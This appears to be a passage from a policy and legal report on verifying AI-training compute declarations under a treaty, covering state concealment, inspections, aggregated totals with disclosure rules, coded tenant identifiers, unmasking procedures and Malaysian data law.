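| Sending personal data out of the EU | Remains, but the authority has to meet the conditions instead of the provider |
| Onward use | Gets worse, because the home government holds the records as well as the verifier |
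| US limits on giving records to the home government | Applies only because of this route; Congress would have to amend the Stored Communications Act and respect the Fourth Amendment |
| State secrets | Moves to the government, which can withhold entries |

For providers that operate in several countries, a treaty could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which each member country declares the plants on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction. Under a similar rule for data centers, records about chips in Ireland would go to the Irish authority, even if the provider were American. Because the Stored Communications Act places no restriction on reports to Irish authorities, Congress would need to create an exception only for sites in the United States.

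But reporting by site makes it easier for a tenant to stay below the threshold. If a tenant split the specimen job evenly across four countries, each country's share would be about 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, no authority would receive a report. The provider should therefore apply the threshold to the tenant's worldwide total and report each site's share to the local authority.

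### When a state protects its own companies

The most serious objection to Route C is that it relies on the honesty of the governments it is supposed to check. A government may want to protect a leading national company or a secret military project, or it may have ordered the forbidden training run itself. The verifier sees only what the authority sends, so it cannot tell from the declaration whether the authority has removed an entry.

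A government could also hold an entry back for a secrecy review instead of deleting it. A chemical plant will still be there when a review ends, but the specimen job lasts only 60 days, and a delay of a few months could give the tenant time to release the model.

The authority could also keep a job out of a declaration by changing the utilisation it assumes. At 40% utilisation, the specimen job comes to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 12%, it comes to just under 10^25 FLOP, so a declaration with a 10^25 threshold would omit it. The authority could say that it was correcting an overestimate, which is part of its role. A fixed formula in the treaty would prevent this, but the authority could still alter the chip count or the dates.

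The provider would have little reason to complain, since it would have filed an accurate report and obeyed its own government. An employee who told the verifier about the change might go to prison for revealing state secrets.

Even governments that don't plan to cheat reserve the right to withhold information and limit access. The American statute on chemical weapons exempts companies from reporting mixtures containing less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical, a type that industry makes in large quantities. The OPCW's members agreed in 2000 to exempt only mixtures with 30% or less. The statute also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Every member of an AI treaty could demand similar exceptions.

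Some governments have lied in their declarations. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004 but kept back a stock of mustard agent, which became known only after Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011. OPCW experts questioned the Assad government for ten years about gaps in Syria's 2013 declaration without resolving most of them. Both cases involved state arsenals rather than private companies' records, but in each the government that filed the declaration also had a motive to conceal information.

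#### Inspections

Inspectors can compare a declaration with physical evidence. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated it had done so several times. The OPCW's members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because such a demand amounts to a public accusation.

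Inspectors could count the chips at a data center and compare their capacity with the declared jobs. A site with 50,000 chips can provide 219 million chip-hours in six months, and the specimen job uses 23 million of them. If the authority deleted that job from the declaration, about a tenth of the site's capacity would have no declared use, which the provider could easily attribute to idle time and small customers. The comparison works much better if providers must account for all their capacity, including a total for tenants below the threshold.

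Electricity use offers another check. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a data center's power consumption into an approximate FLOP count. They caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. If a declaration left out a tenth of the data center's computation, the gap might well fall within the margin of error.

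#### Matching independent records

A transaction is harder to falsify when someone else also has a record of it. The OPCW compares what exporting and importing countries report about the same chemicals. The figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules on mixtures, so a mismatch justifies asking the countries about it but not accusing them of falsification.

For AI, Wasil and colleagues propose using customs data on chip shipments and financial records of large purchases. Customs data might show that a country has imported far more chips than its declared data centers contain. But a state can use older or domestically made chips, and buyers can hide behind shell companies. These records are also more useful for finding a hidden data center than for detecting a deleted job at a known one.

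Comparing two countries' declarations would help more in detecting deleted jobs. If the treaty required tenants as well as providers to report large rentals, an Indian company's job in Ireland would appear in both countries' declarations, and hiding it would require both governments' help. But if the tenant, the provider and the data center are all in one country, a single government controls both reports, so the comparison is weakest for domestic companies, which a government has most reason to protect.

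#### Sampling by the verifier

The verifier could also check a random selection of the provider's original invoices. Suppose a provider has records of 200 large jobs and the authority has deleted 10 of them from the declaration. Inspectors who check 20 of the 200 at random have a 66% chance of finding at least one deleted job. If the authority has deleted only one, the chance falls to 10%. A government that deleted one job from every twice-yearly declaration would have a 65% chance of being caught over five years.

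Sampling is therefore quite good at exposing a government that routinely shields companies, but poor at exposing a single secret training run. Inspectors could improve their chances by checking the largest invoices first. They would have to draw the sample from the provider's books, at its office, because the declaration would contain only the entries that the government had left in. Sampling will find nothing if the provider has falsified its books too.

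#### Information from people

Baker and colleagues would add three sources of information that do not depend on the declaration or need new technology: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Whistleblowing and interviews work better when many people know about the violation and some of them are unwilling to lie. A treaty would have to protect people who report violations from prosecution under secrecy laws, and the governments most likely to cheat would be slow to accept that protection.

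A determined government with its own chips and loyal staff could probably get a false declaration past most of these checks. Shielding a favoured company is riskier, because the altered record must stay consistent with invoices, power use and other countries' files for years.

A treaty can let a national authority black out a field but never remove an entry, which makes quiet deletion harder to excuse. The authority would have to mark the field as withheld and give a general reason, such as national security. The OPCW's policy already forbids members to use confidentiality to conceal non-compliance, and by seeing which fields were withheld, the verifier would at least know where to start asking questions.

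## Reporting totals instead of names

A treaty could go further than letting governments black out single fields, by giving the verifier only totals for groups of tenants. An entry might read "Country A, first quarter: five tenants, 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP in large jobs". It could also cover a single site or a whole year. The declaration would then omit each tenant's name, parent company, contact person, addresses and means of payment.

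Either each provider or the national authority can calculate the totals. If each provider does it, no outsider sees the individual records, but the total covers only that provider's tenants, and a specialised AI cloud may have just ten. If the national authority adds up the figures of all providers, each total covers more tenants. But the authority must first receive the full records, so the American limits on giving customer records to the home government still apply to that step.

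### Totals in chemical declarations and energy reports

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention file *aggregate national data* every year. For chemicals on the treaty's Schedule 2, they report how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with the trade figures broken down by partner country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, they report production, imports and exports. They file these totals in addition to declarations for individual plants. Some plant figures are protected because members report them as ranges rather than exact amounts. For a Schedule 3 plant, for example, they report whether it made 30 to 200 tonnes of a chemical, 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and so on up to "above 100,000".

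The EU's energy reporting covers the same kind of buildings as a cloud declaration. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database, through a national scheme where one exists. The public sees much less than the operators report:

| Published for each member state and the EU | Confidential for each site |
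|---|---|
| Number of reporting data centers, and how many are in each size category | Name, owner, operator and location |
| Total installed power, energy use and water use | Installed power, energy use and water use |
| Average efficiency, including by type and size if a group has at least three data centers | Efficiency, server and storage capacity, network traffic |

The Commission can see every site's figures, while a member state can see only those from its own territory. This arrangement would suit an AI treaty better than the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that all members receive each other's declarations.

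#### The dispute over secrecy

The secrecy clause is controversial. In early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked the Commission to classify all figures for individual sites as confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the final text followed their wording almost exactly. Microsoft argued in its submission, quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, that competitors could see from energy and traffic figures where demand was growing, and that attackers could learn from bandwidth figures how much traffic would disable a site. Providers could make the first argument about chip counts too.

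Critics of the secrecy clause rely on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could breach EU transparency rules. Landmark Chambers points to a 2010 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh secrecy against the public interest in each case, even if a general rule sets criteria for doing so. An AI treaty with a blanket secrecy clause could face the same objection if its declarations included electricity use.

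The Commission answered that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, it feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's figures. But reporting has been poor even with confidentiality. Only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered just 80% of their data reliable. Many operators left out some or all of the required data because they regarded it as business confidential, according to the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification body. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) notes that operators that only rent out space also had difficulty because their tenants own the servers and were reluctant to share figures. A law on AI declarations would need penalties as well as confidentiality, and would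 need to require tenants to supply figures the landlord lacks.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). The Commission had proposed a smaller change in March. Its draft would lift confidentiality only for the information on a new public label for each site (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, 2026). The label would show the site's name, operator, location, size category and efficiency classes, but not its total energy use (European Commission, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, 2026). The Commission put forward a later version on 21 September 2026, subject to two months' scrutiny by Parliament and the Council. It expected the first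 labels in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026).

Under both the Convention and the EU scheme, the body in charge receives figures for individual sites as well as totals. An AI verifier given only national totals would know about as much as the public now knows about European data centers.

### How a total can expose the largest tenant

Suppose a treaty sets its compute threshold at 10^24 FLOP, and five tenants in one country exceed it in the same quarter. They use 6.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The national authority publishes the total, 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the number of tenants.

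An outsider who assumed that one tenant had used all of it would overestimate the largest tenant by 40%. The second-largest tenant can do much better by subtracting its own use:

$$8.4 - 1.5 = 6.9$$

This is 15% above the true figure of 6.0. A rival that saw the specimen record's chip count and dates, and assumed utilisation between 30% and 50%, could be wrong by 25% in either direction. The total would give this competitor a better estimate than some of the fields it was meant to replace.

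Statistical offices have the same problem with industries that one company dominates. Their simplest safeguard is a *minimum-count rule*, which allows them to publish a total only if it covers at least a set number of contributors, often three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. The total for the five tenants meets a three-contributor minimum, even though one tenant accounts for 71% of it.

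The *p-percent rule* takes size into account. The office withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within *p* percent. If *T* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the office withholds the total when

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1.$$

In the example, the left side is 8.4 − 6.0 − 1.5 = 0.9, which is what the three smallest tenants used between them. This is 15% of 6.0, so the authority may publish the total at *p* = 10, where the minimum is 0.6, but must withhold it at *p* = 20, where the minimum is 1.2.

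Statistical offices often keep the value of *p* secret because knowing it helps a competitor narrow its estimate. If the second-largest tenant knows that *p* is 10, it can infer from the total's publication that the three smallest tenants together used at least a tenth as much as the largest. The largest can then have used no more than 6.9 ÷ 1.1 = 6.27, which is within 5% of the true figure. A treaty could put *p* in a confidential annex.

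The authority should also count companies with the same parent as one tenant. If the second- and third-largest tenants belonged to one group, that group could subtract its own 1.9 from the total and get 6.5, which overestimates the largest tenant's figure by about 8%. The total would then fail even at *p* = 10.

A high compute threshold makes it harder to hide individual tenants' use in a total. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, only the two largest tenants would appear in the total, and each could calculate the other's use exactly by subtracting its own. A high threshold makes individual declarations easier to defend, but it also excludes the small tenants whose use would help to disguise the largest one's.

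### Recovering a withheld total

Withholding a figure achieves little if readers can work it out from the others. Suppose the five tenants all use Site A, and the authority withholds that site's total but publishes the rest:

| Site | Large jobs (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Site A | Withheld |
| Site B | 7.1 |
| Site C | 4.5 |
| Country | 20.0 |

Anyone can subtract 7.1 and 4.5 from 20.0 and get 8.4. To prevent this, the authority has to withhold a second figure, such as Site B's, so that readers can calculate only the sum of the two withheld figures. It should test that sum under the p-percent rule too. If it publishes figures by both site and quarter, it has to protect both the rows and the columns of the table against this kind of subtraction.

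Comparing totals from different periods can also reveal a single tenant's use. If the largest tenant finishes its job and the other four continue as before, the total falls from 8.4 to 2.4, and the difference of 6.0 is the largest tenant's use.

The EU energy rules have a gap of this kind. Their three-site minimum applies to the averages, but not to a country's total installed power or its number of data centers in each size category. A country might have three small data centers, which by definition have 0.5 to 1 MW each, and one very large one. If the published total is 100 MW, the large site must have between 97 and 98.5 MW. A treaty should apply its disclosure rules to every published figure, including the national total.

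### What the verifier loses

Suppose the treaty limits each tenant to 5 × 10^25 FLOP a quarter. The largest tenant has broken the limit, but the total of 8.4 would be the same if each of the five had used 1.68. The verifier knows only that the largest tenant used at least the average, 1.68, and at most 8.0, since the other four must each have passed the threshold of 0.1. For any limit between those two figures, the verifier cannot tell from the total whether a tenant broke it.

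Totals also hide jobs that a tenant splits between providers. If the largest tenant rented a third of its computing power from each of three companies, each provider would count it as one tenant with 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A national authority that held the names could add the three figures together, but a verifier with only the providers' totals could do so only if the totals included codes that linked the entries.

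Inspectors also could not use a national total to decide whom to visit. Site totals would at least let them choose a building, where they could read the provider's customer list. But a single site has fewer tenants than a country, so its total is more likely to fail the p-percent rule.

The authority can avoid some of this loss by giving the verifier more detail than it publishes. Disclosure rules protect tenants from competitors and the public, so they need not apply to a confidential file that only inspectors read. Sending unsuppressed site totals to the verifier would still raise the legal questions about foreign disclosure, particularly when a site has only one or two large tenants.

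### Comparing totals with chips and electricity

National totals are more useful for checking whether a country's declarations are plausible as a whole. Suppose customs records suggest that the country has 100,000 chips like those in the specimen record. At 40% utilisation, they could perform

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

in a 90-day quarter. The declared large jobs account for 27% of that, and small jobs and idle chips might explain the rest. If the declared use exceeded what the known chips could do, the verifier would have reason to suspect unrecorded chips or a wrong assumption about speed.

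The declared jobs should also match the site's electricity use. At the same speed and utilisation, 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 58 million chip-hours. If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, the jobs would use about 82 gigawatt-hours. If the site used far more than that, the verifier would have reason to ask why.

In the EU, the energy database could supply part of the comparison, since operators report their computing equipment's electricity use separately from the site's total. But those figures are annual, many sites are missing, and a national AI authority would need a legal basis to use confidential data that operators supplied for another purpose.

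Neither comparison requires a tenant's name. Negotiators could also use totals to see how many tenants a proposed threshold would affect and whether large jobs are growing faster than the stock of chips.

### How the law treats totals

The GDPR does not cover a total from which nobody can reasonably identify an individual. But if the only tenant in a group is a sole trader, the total is still that person's data. The Data Act may still protect a total that identifies nobody against foreign government access, because its definition of non-personal data has no exception for statistics. A total is also less likely to reveal a tenant's trade secret, so a legal conflict is less likely to stop a provider from complying.

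In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when a provider can give the government information "pertaining to" a customer. A provider can argue that a total for many customers does not pertain to any one of them. The federal privacy rules for telephone companies support this argument, since they treat aggregate customer information separately and allow carriers to disclose it. But a customer could reply that Congress wrote no such exception into the Stored Communications Act. The provider's argument is weakest when one customer accounts for most of the total, because the government could then infer that customer's use. Reporting totals would also leave the provider with its own Fourth Amendment claim to privacy in how busy its sites are.

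Chinese law exempts anonymised information from its personal information rules. But a provider still needs approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law to send a total to a foreign law enforcement body, and a national total might count as important data.

Whether a total discloses confidential information under a contract or trade secret law depends on what a reader can infer from it. A total that fails the p-percent rule could disclose a tenant's confidential usage almost as clearly as a named entry. A site total can also be the provider's own secret.

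Aggregation helps least with state secrets. Including more tenants in a total protects each company better, but it also brings the total closer to a figure for the country's whole computing capacity, which a government may want to hide. Governments might prefer to report ranges, as chemical plants do, but ranges make cheating easier. If an authority reported the example's total as a range of 5 to 10 × 10^25 FLOP, it could leave out a job the size of the specimen, reducing the total from 8.4 to 5.1 × 10^25, without changing its declaration.

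## Replacing names with codes

Codes keep more detail than totals do. The verifier still receives a record for each large job, but with a code such as "7F3A" in place of the tenant's name. If a tenant's code stays the same across records, the verifier can also add up everything that tenant has rented.

### Coded data under the GDPR

ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR's definition of the term requires the holder to protect the information needed to decode the data and to keep it separate from that data. In a declaration, that information is the list or key that connects codes to tenants.

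In January 2025 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines under which coded data remain personal data if someone could link them back to an individual (SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025)). That September the Court of Justice took a more flexible view in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could decode, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*.

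Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* reports that the Court held that coded data are not always personal data "in all cases and for every person". They are personal data for a recipient such as Deloitte only if it could identify people by means it is reasonably likely to use. But the Court rejected the SRB's argument that this freed it from having to tell people about Deloitte. That duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, and the SRB knew who had written them. A provider would likewise have to tell a sole trader that a verifier will receive the coded record.

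In February 2026, the EDPB was still revising its guidelines to take account of the ruling, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

#### A verifier that holds only codes

The ruling affects few entries in a declaration, because most tenants are ordinary companies, and neither their names nor their codes are personal data. It matters for sole traders and individual owners. The provider can leave out contact persons, so they don't need codes.

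The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July, suggests that a verifier would hold personal data about sole traders even without the key. If the law gives a recipient access to the additional information needed to identify someone, the EDPB counts that access as a means the recipient is reasonably likely to use. A treaty that lets the verifier unmask suspicious tenants gives it that access.

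Removing the right to unmask might not be enough, because a recipient can identify people without learning their names. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising company that receives only codes from several websites, links each user's visits and decides which adverts to show that user. A verifier that links jobs by code and decides which tenant to investigate does something similar.

A treaty could forbid the verifier from identifying tenants except through an agreed procedure. A Council of the EU document cites a 2025 EU regulation that places a similar ban on users of health data. The EDPB accepts that a legal ban can make identification unlikely, unless there is evidence that the people it binds ignore it. A contractual ban carries less weight. Since an international organisation's staff usually have immunity, a treaty ban would be a useful safeguard but a weak argument that the GDPR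 does not apply.

Drafters should therefore assume that the GDPR's transfer rules cover coded entries about individuals. They should also have providers send those entries in a separate file, because the EDPB would treat a mixed dataset as personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately. Codes still help legally because they limit the harm from a leak and make it easier to show that the treaty collects no more than is strictly necessary.

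#### Proposals to change the definition

The Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus, as quoted in National Law Review, that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, even if a later recipient could. This would have helped a verifier with no right to match the codes to names. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the text did not accurately reflect *EDPS v SRB*, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

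*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the member states' October position leaves the definition of personal data unchanged but adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, also opposes amending the definition, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). The test from *EDPS v SRB* will therefore probably survive the negotiations.

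### Why codes do less under other laws

Other laws mostly protect the record itself, whether or not it names anyone.

- **China.** A provider needs the same approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law whether the record carries a name or a code. The privacy law's exemption for anonymised information does not cover information that someone can decode. Codes also do nothing to hide sites and capacity.
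- **United States.** Under the Stored Communications Act, a record of one customer's job still pertains to that customer when a code replaces the name, and the Act has no exception for coded records. A foreign verifier could lawfully receive the name anyway.
- **Contracts.** A code helps if the contract keeps the tenant's identity secret. If the contract protects usage figures, the provider still discloses them.

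### Scrambling company numbers

The simplest way to make codes is with a *hash function*, a public formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can run the formula backwards. Each provider could hash the tenant's Legal Entity Identifier, an international company number, and all would get the same code for the same company without coordinating.

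Anyone could work out which customer each code stands for, because the identifiers are public and there are only about 3 million of them. An ordinary laptop can compute at least a million hashes a second, so an outsider could hash the whole register in about three seconds and then look up every code in the declaration.

A deliberately slow hash function hardly helps. If each hash took a tenth of a second, hashing the register would take three and a half days on one processor core, or 50 minutes on 100 cores. A rival checking only 200 likely AI developers would need 20 seconds.

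### Adding a secret key

A *keyed hash* mixes a secret number into the formula. With a key of 256 bits there are far too many possibilities to try, so an outsider can no longer build the lookup table. Anyone who has the key can still build it in seconds, so the protection depends on who holds the key:

| Key holder | Jobs the verifier can link | Who can decode | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider, with its own key | Those at one provider | That provider | Jobs split between providers stay hidden |
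| All providers, with a shared key | Those at all providers | Any provider that obtains the codes | One hacked provider exposes every tenant |
| National authority | Those in one country | The authority | It must receive every name, and could give a favoured company two codes |
| Verifier | Those in all countries | The verifier | The codes hide nothing from the verifier |

If the verifier holds the key, the codes protect tenants only from outsiders who steal the declarations. A national authority is a reasonable key holder where it already receives the names, as on Route C.

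Whoever holds the key should replace it periodically, because a permanent code lets the verifier build up a history of each tenant. But a job running when the key changes would appear under two codes. The declaration could list both codes for such jobs, so the verifier can still add up the two parts.

### Private matching

With *private matching*, which cryptographers call private set intersection, two parties can find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, provider A chooses a secret number *a* and provider B chooses *b*. Each converts its tenants' company numbers into values *H*(*x*) in a mathematical system where raising a value to a secret power is easy but undoing it is impractical. A raises its values to the power *a*, B raises its own to the power *b*, and they exchange the results. Each then applies its secret number to the other's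 list. The order makes no difference:

$$\left(H(x)^{a}\right)^{b} = \left(H(x)^{b}\right)^{a}$$

A tenant on both lists therefore produces the same final value twice, while the other values match nothing and reveal no names.

Web browsers already use methods related to private matching to check passwords against lists of leaked ones without revealing the passwords. But comparing providers' customer lists in pairs becomes cumbersome, since 20 providers form 190 pairs. A dishonest provider could also add its rival's likely customers to its own list and see which ones match. Sending the results only to the verifier would be safer.

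The same mathematics offers a better way to manage a key. The provider disguises a company number by raising *H*(*x*) to a random power and sends the result to a key service. The service applies its key without learning the number and returns the output. The provider, which never learns the key, then removes the disguise to get the tenant's code. Every provider gets the same code for the same tenant.

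The service could also split the key between two offices, such as an American and a Chinese one, that each apply their part in turn, so that neither could decode a declaration alone. The offices would have to limit how many codes each provider can request, because otherwise a provider could submit the entire public register and build its own lookup table. A provider with 200 large tenants has no reason to request 3 million codes.

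### A job split between three providers

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP, and a tenant uses 0.4 × 10^26 at each of three providers. At each one, that is about 72 days on a cluster like the specimen's. Whether the verifier finds out about the total of 1.2 × 10^26 depends on three choices:

| Reporting threshold | Company number used for the code | Key | What the verifier sees |
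|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Any | Any | Nothing |
| 10^25 FLOP | Ultimate parent's | One per provider | Three tenants with 0.4 × 10^26 each |
| 10^25 FLOP | Each subsidiary's | Common to all | Three tenants, if a different subsidiary signed each contract |
| 10^25 FLOP | Ultimate parent's | Common to all | One tenant with 1.2 × 10^26 |

The reporting threshold has to be well below the limit, because a tenant can hide almost the threshold amount of computation at every provider. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenant would need more than ten providers to pass the limit without appearing in any declaration. It could also hide only part of its use. If 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP were declared and the tenant used another 0.09 × 10^26, undeclared, at each of two other providers, the real total would be 1.08 × 10^26. The verifier should therefore ask questions before a declared total reaches the limit.

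The key must be the same across all countries and providers, or the tenant could avoid having its rentals linked by renting in three countries. Codes also cannot link companies that hide their common owner, so the provider has to establish who the ultimate parent is before it makes the code.

Even a correct total of 1.2 × 10^26 does not prove a violation, since the tenant may have trained three separate models.

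### Recognising a tenant without its name

A coded record still contains the job's size, site and dates. Suppose a declaration lists 200 jobs, spread evenly over 20 sites, with start dates spread randomly over 26 weeks. Each job shares its site with nine others, and the chance that none of them started in the same week is

$$\left(\frac{25}{26}\right)^{9} \approx 70\%.$$

Most jobs are therefore unique by site and week, even without the chip count. A unique record does not by itself identify a tenant, but a press release about a new cluster, or a model launched a few weeks after a job ended, could reveal the name. The EDPB warns that detailed individual records are especially easy to re-identify, and that AI agents will probably make this easier still.

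Giving each customer a constant code reveals split jobs, but it also means that recognising one of a customer's jobs exposes all the others. If an analyst works out from a press release that 7F3A is a certain company, every other entry for 7F3A shows where else that company rents and how much.

Less precise dates make customers harder to identify. If the declaration gives only the month in which each job started, the chance of a unique combination of site and month falls to about 19%. But the verifier needs exact dates to compare jobs with a site's electricity use. The treaty could leave the exact dates with the provider, where inspectors can read them. In a country with only a handful of large tenants, rounding the dates will not hide those tenants any better than totals do.

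### When the verifier may learn a name

A treaty needs a procedure for unmasking, and the grounds should be specific enough for a reviewer to check. Existing treaties offer models for parts of it, but the following combination is only a suggestion:

1. **Grounds.** The verifier may act if the linked total for one code exceeds the limit, if a declared job does not fit the site's chips or electricity use, or if a whistleblower provides credible evidence of a violation.
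2. **Questions under the code.** The verifier first sends its questions through the national authority. In the split-job example, it would ask whether the three jobs trained one model. A tenant with a good explanation can stay anonymous. The verifier may skip this step if a warning would let the tenant destroy evidence.
3. **Written request.** If the answers are unsatisfactory, the verifier asks for the name behind one code and explains why it needs it.
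4. **Independent review.** A reviewer with no interest in the data decides within, say, ten working days. The national authority may object but cannot veto the request.
5. **Disclosure and check.** The provider that filed the record gives the tenant's name to the national authority, which passes it on. The verifier then has the key service compute the code for that name. If it doesn't match 7F3A, someone has given a false name, either now or in the original declaration.
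6. **Limits afterwards.** Only the inspectors on the case may see the name, and they may use it only to check compliance with the treaty. They inform the tenant once this would no longer harm the inquiry, and delete the name if they find no violation.

A government that wants to protect a company may refuse to disclose. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the refusing state has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The treaty should also set a deadline for disclosure, so a government cannot refuse by delaying indefinitely.

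Unmasking is a new disclosure, so the laws that protect names apply again. A Chinese provider, for example, would need a law or standing approval that covers unmasking as well as routine declarations.

### Proving facts about a workload

Cryptography can sometimes hide the figures as well as the names. Each provider could send a *commitment*, a sealed value that hides a number but prevents the provider from changing it later. Some commitments can be added together without being opened. In the split-job example, the three providers could together prove whether the sum is below 10^26 without revealing the three figures. These methods are well established, but they prove only that the arithmetic is right. If a provider seals 0.2 instead of 0.4, the proof will still work.

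Proving what the chips did is much harder. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can in principle show that it trained a model in a stated way without revealing the model or the data, but producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. In 2024 a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. The largest language models have at least ten thousand times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps.

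Baker and colleagues therefore look mainly to hardware, and describe three technical approaches:

| Approach | What it could show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs ran, from records the chips keep for confidential analysis | Thoroughly checked designs that chipmakers adopt; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared job | Suitable devices, and a reliable way to show that the chips ran nothing else |
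| Sensors, for example for power use, combined with re-running part of the job | Whether the declared work gives the stated results and accounts for the site's capacity | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests for code or data designed to fool the check |

Owners could add some of the external devices to existing data centers. Re-running part of a job would probably also require a small separate cluster that both sides trust, because the verifier would otherwise have to rely on the computers it is checking.

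These three approaches could resolve questions that a coded declaration leaves open, such as whether three jobs of 0.4 × 10^26 trained one model or three. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all of the approaches until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and testing by people who try to defeat the systems. Until the technology improves, a verifier will have to ask 7F3A what it trained.

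## A worked case: five tenants and the clauses a treaty would need

Suppose five tenants each run a job the size of the specimen, using 16,000 chips for 60 days:

- a German company, at an American provider's site in Dublin
- an American developer, at an American provider's site in Virginia
- the Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company, at a Malaysian provider's site in Johor
- a Chinese developer, at a Chinese provider's site in China
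- a defence ministry, under a classified contract with a provider in its own country

Each provider has trimmed the record by giving a general mailbox instead of a contact person, stating only the type of payment and leaving out login addresses. No individual owns any of the tenants. On Route A, the US government checks the jobs in Malaysia and China, and the Chinese government checks those in Ireland and Virginia.

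### Malaysian law on disclosing tenants

Chinese companies have good reason to rent in Malaysia. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to export advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). If that half ran only AI chips, at 1.4 kW each, it could hold 500,000 of them, or 31 clusters like the specimen's. The true number is lower, because Malaysian sites also host social media and online shops.

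Teoh reports that Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to reveal their end users. Malaysia also requires no licence to import AI chips, although since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. The government therefore has some control over where the chips go, but no routine way of learning who uses them.

Malaysia also has no general blocking law like Article 36 of China's Data Security Law. A provider that wants to report a tenant mainly has to consider its contract, the common-law duty of confidence, and data protection law if the record mentions individuals.

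#### Entries about individuals

Malaysia's *Personal Data Protection Act 2010* protects only individuals, so it does not cover the trimmed record. The Act would apply if the provider added a named contact person, but it is looser than the GDPR about which legal obligations can justify a report. The GDPR accepts only obligations created by EU or member-state law, while section 6 of the Malaysian Act accepts "any legal obligation" except one that a contract imposes. A provider could argue that a binding American rule qualifies, but a Malaysian court might well read the phrase as meaning Malaysian law.

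The exclusion of contracts already matters for Nvidia's cloud partners. According to Teoh, Nvidia requires them to supply some know-your-customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Because the duty to supply this information comes from a contract, a partner that sends Nvidia the names of individuals needs their consent or some other ground.

Under section 8, without the individual's consent, a provider may disclose personal data only for the purpose it collected them for or a directly related one, and only to the kinds of recipient listed in its privacy notice. Section 39 makes an exception for disclosures that a law requires or authorises. Transfers abroad must also meet a separate test. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Malaysia* explains that since April 2025 a company may send personal data to countries with similar laws or equivalent protection. Otherwise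 it needs an exception, such as consent or proof that it took all reasonable steps to prevent uses that would break the Act. A provider could hardly prove that it had taken such steps with BIS.

Under Route C, the Act would stop protecting people once the record reached the national authority, because it does not apply to the federal or state governments. A Malaysian statute on declarations would therefore have to set its own limits on use and storage. It would also have to authorise officials to send records abroad, since section 203A of the Penal Code makes it a crime to disclose information obtained while performing duties under a written law.

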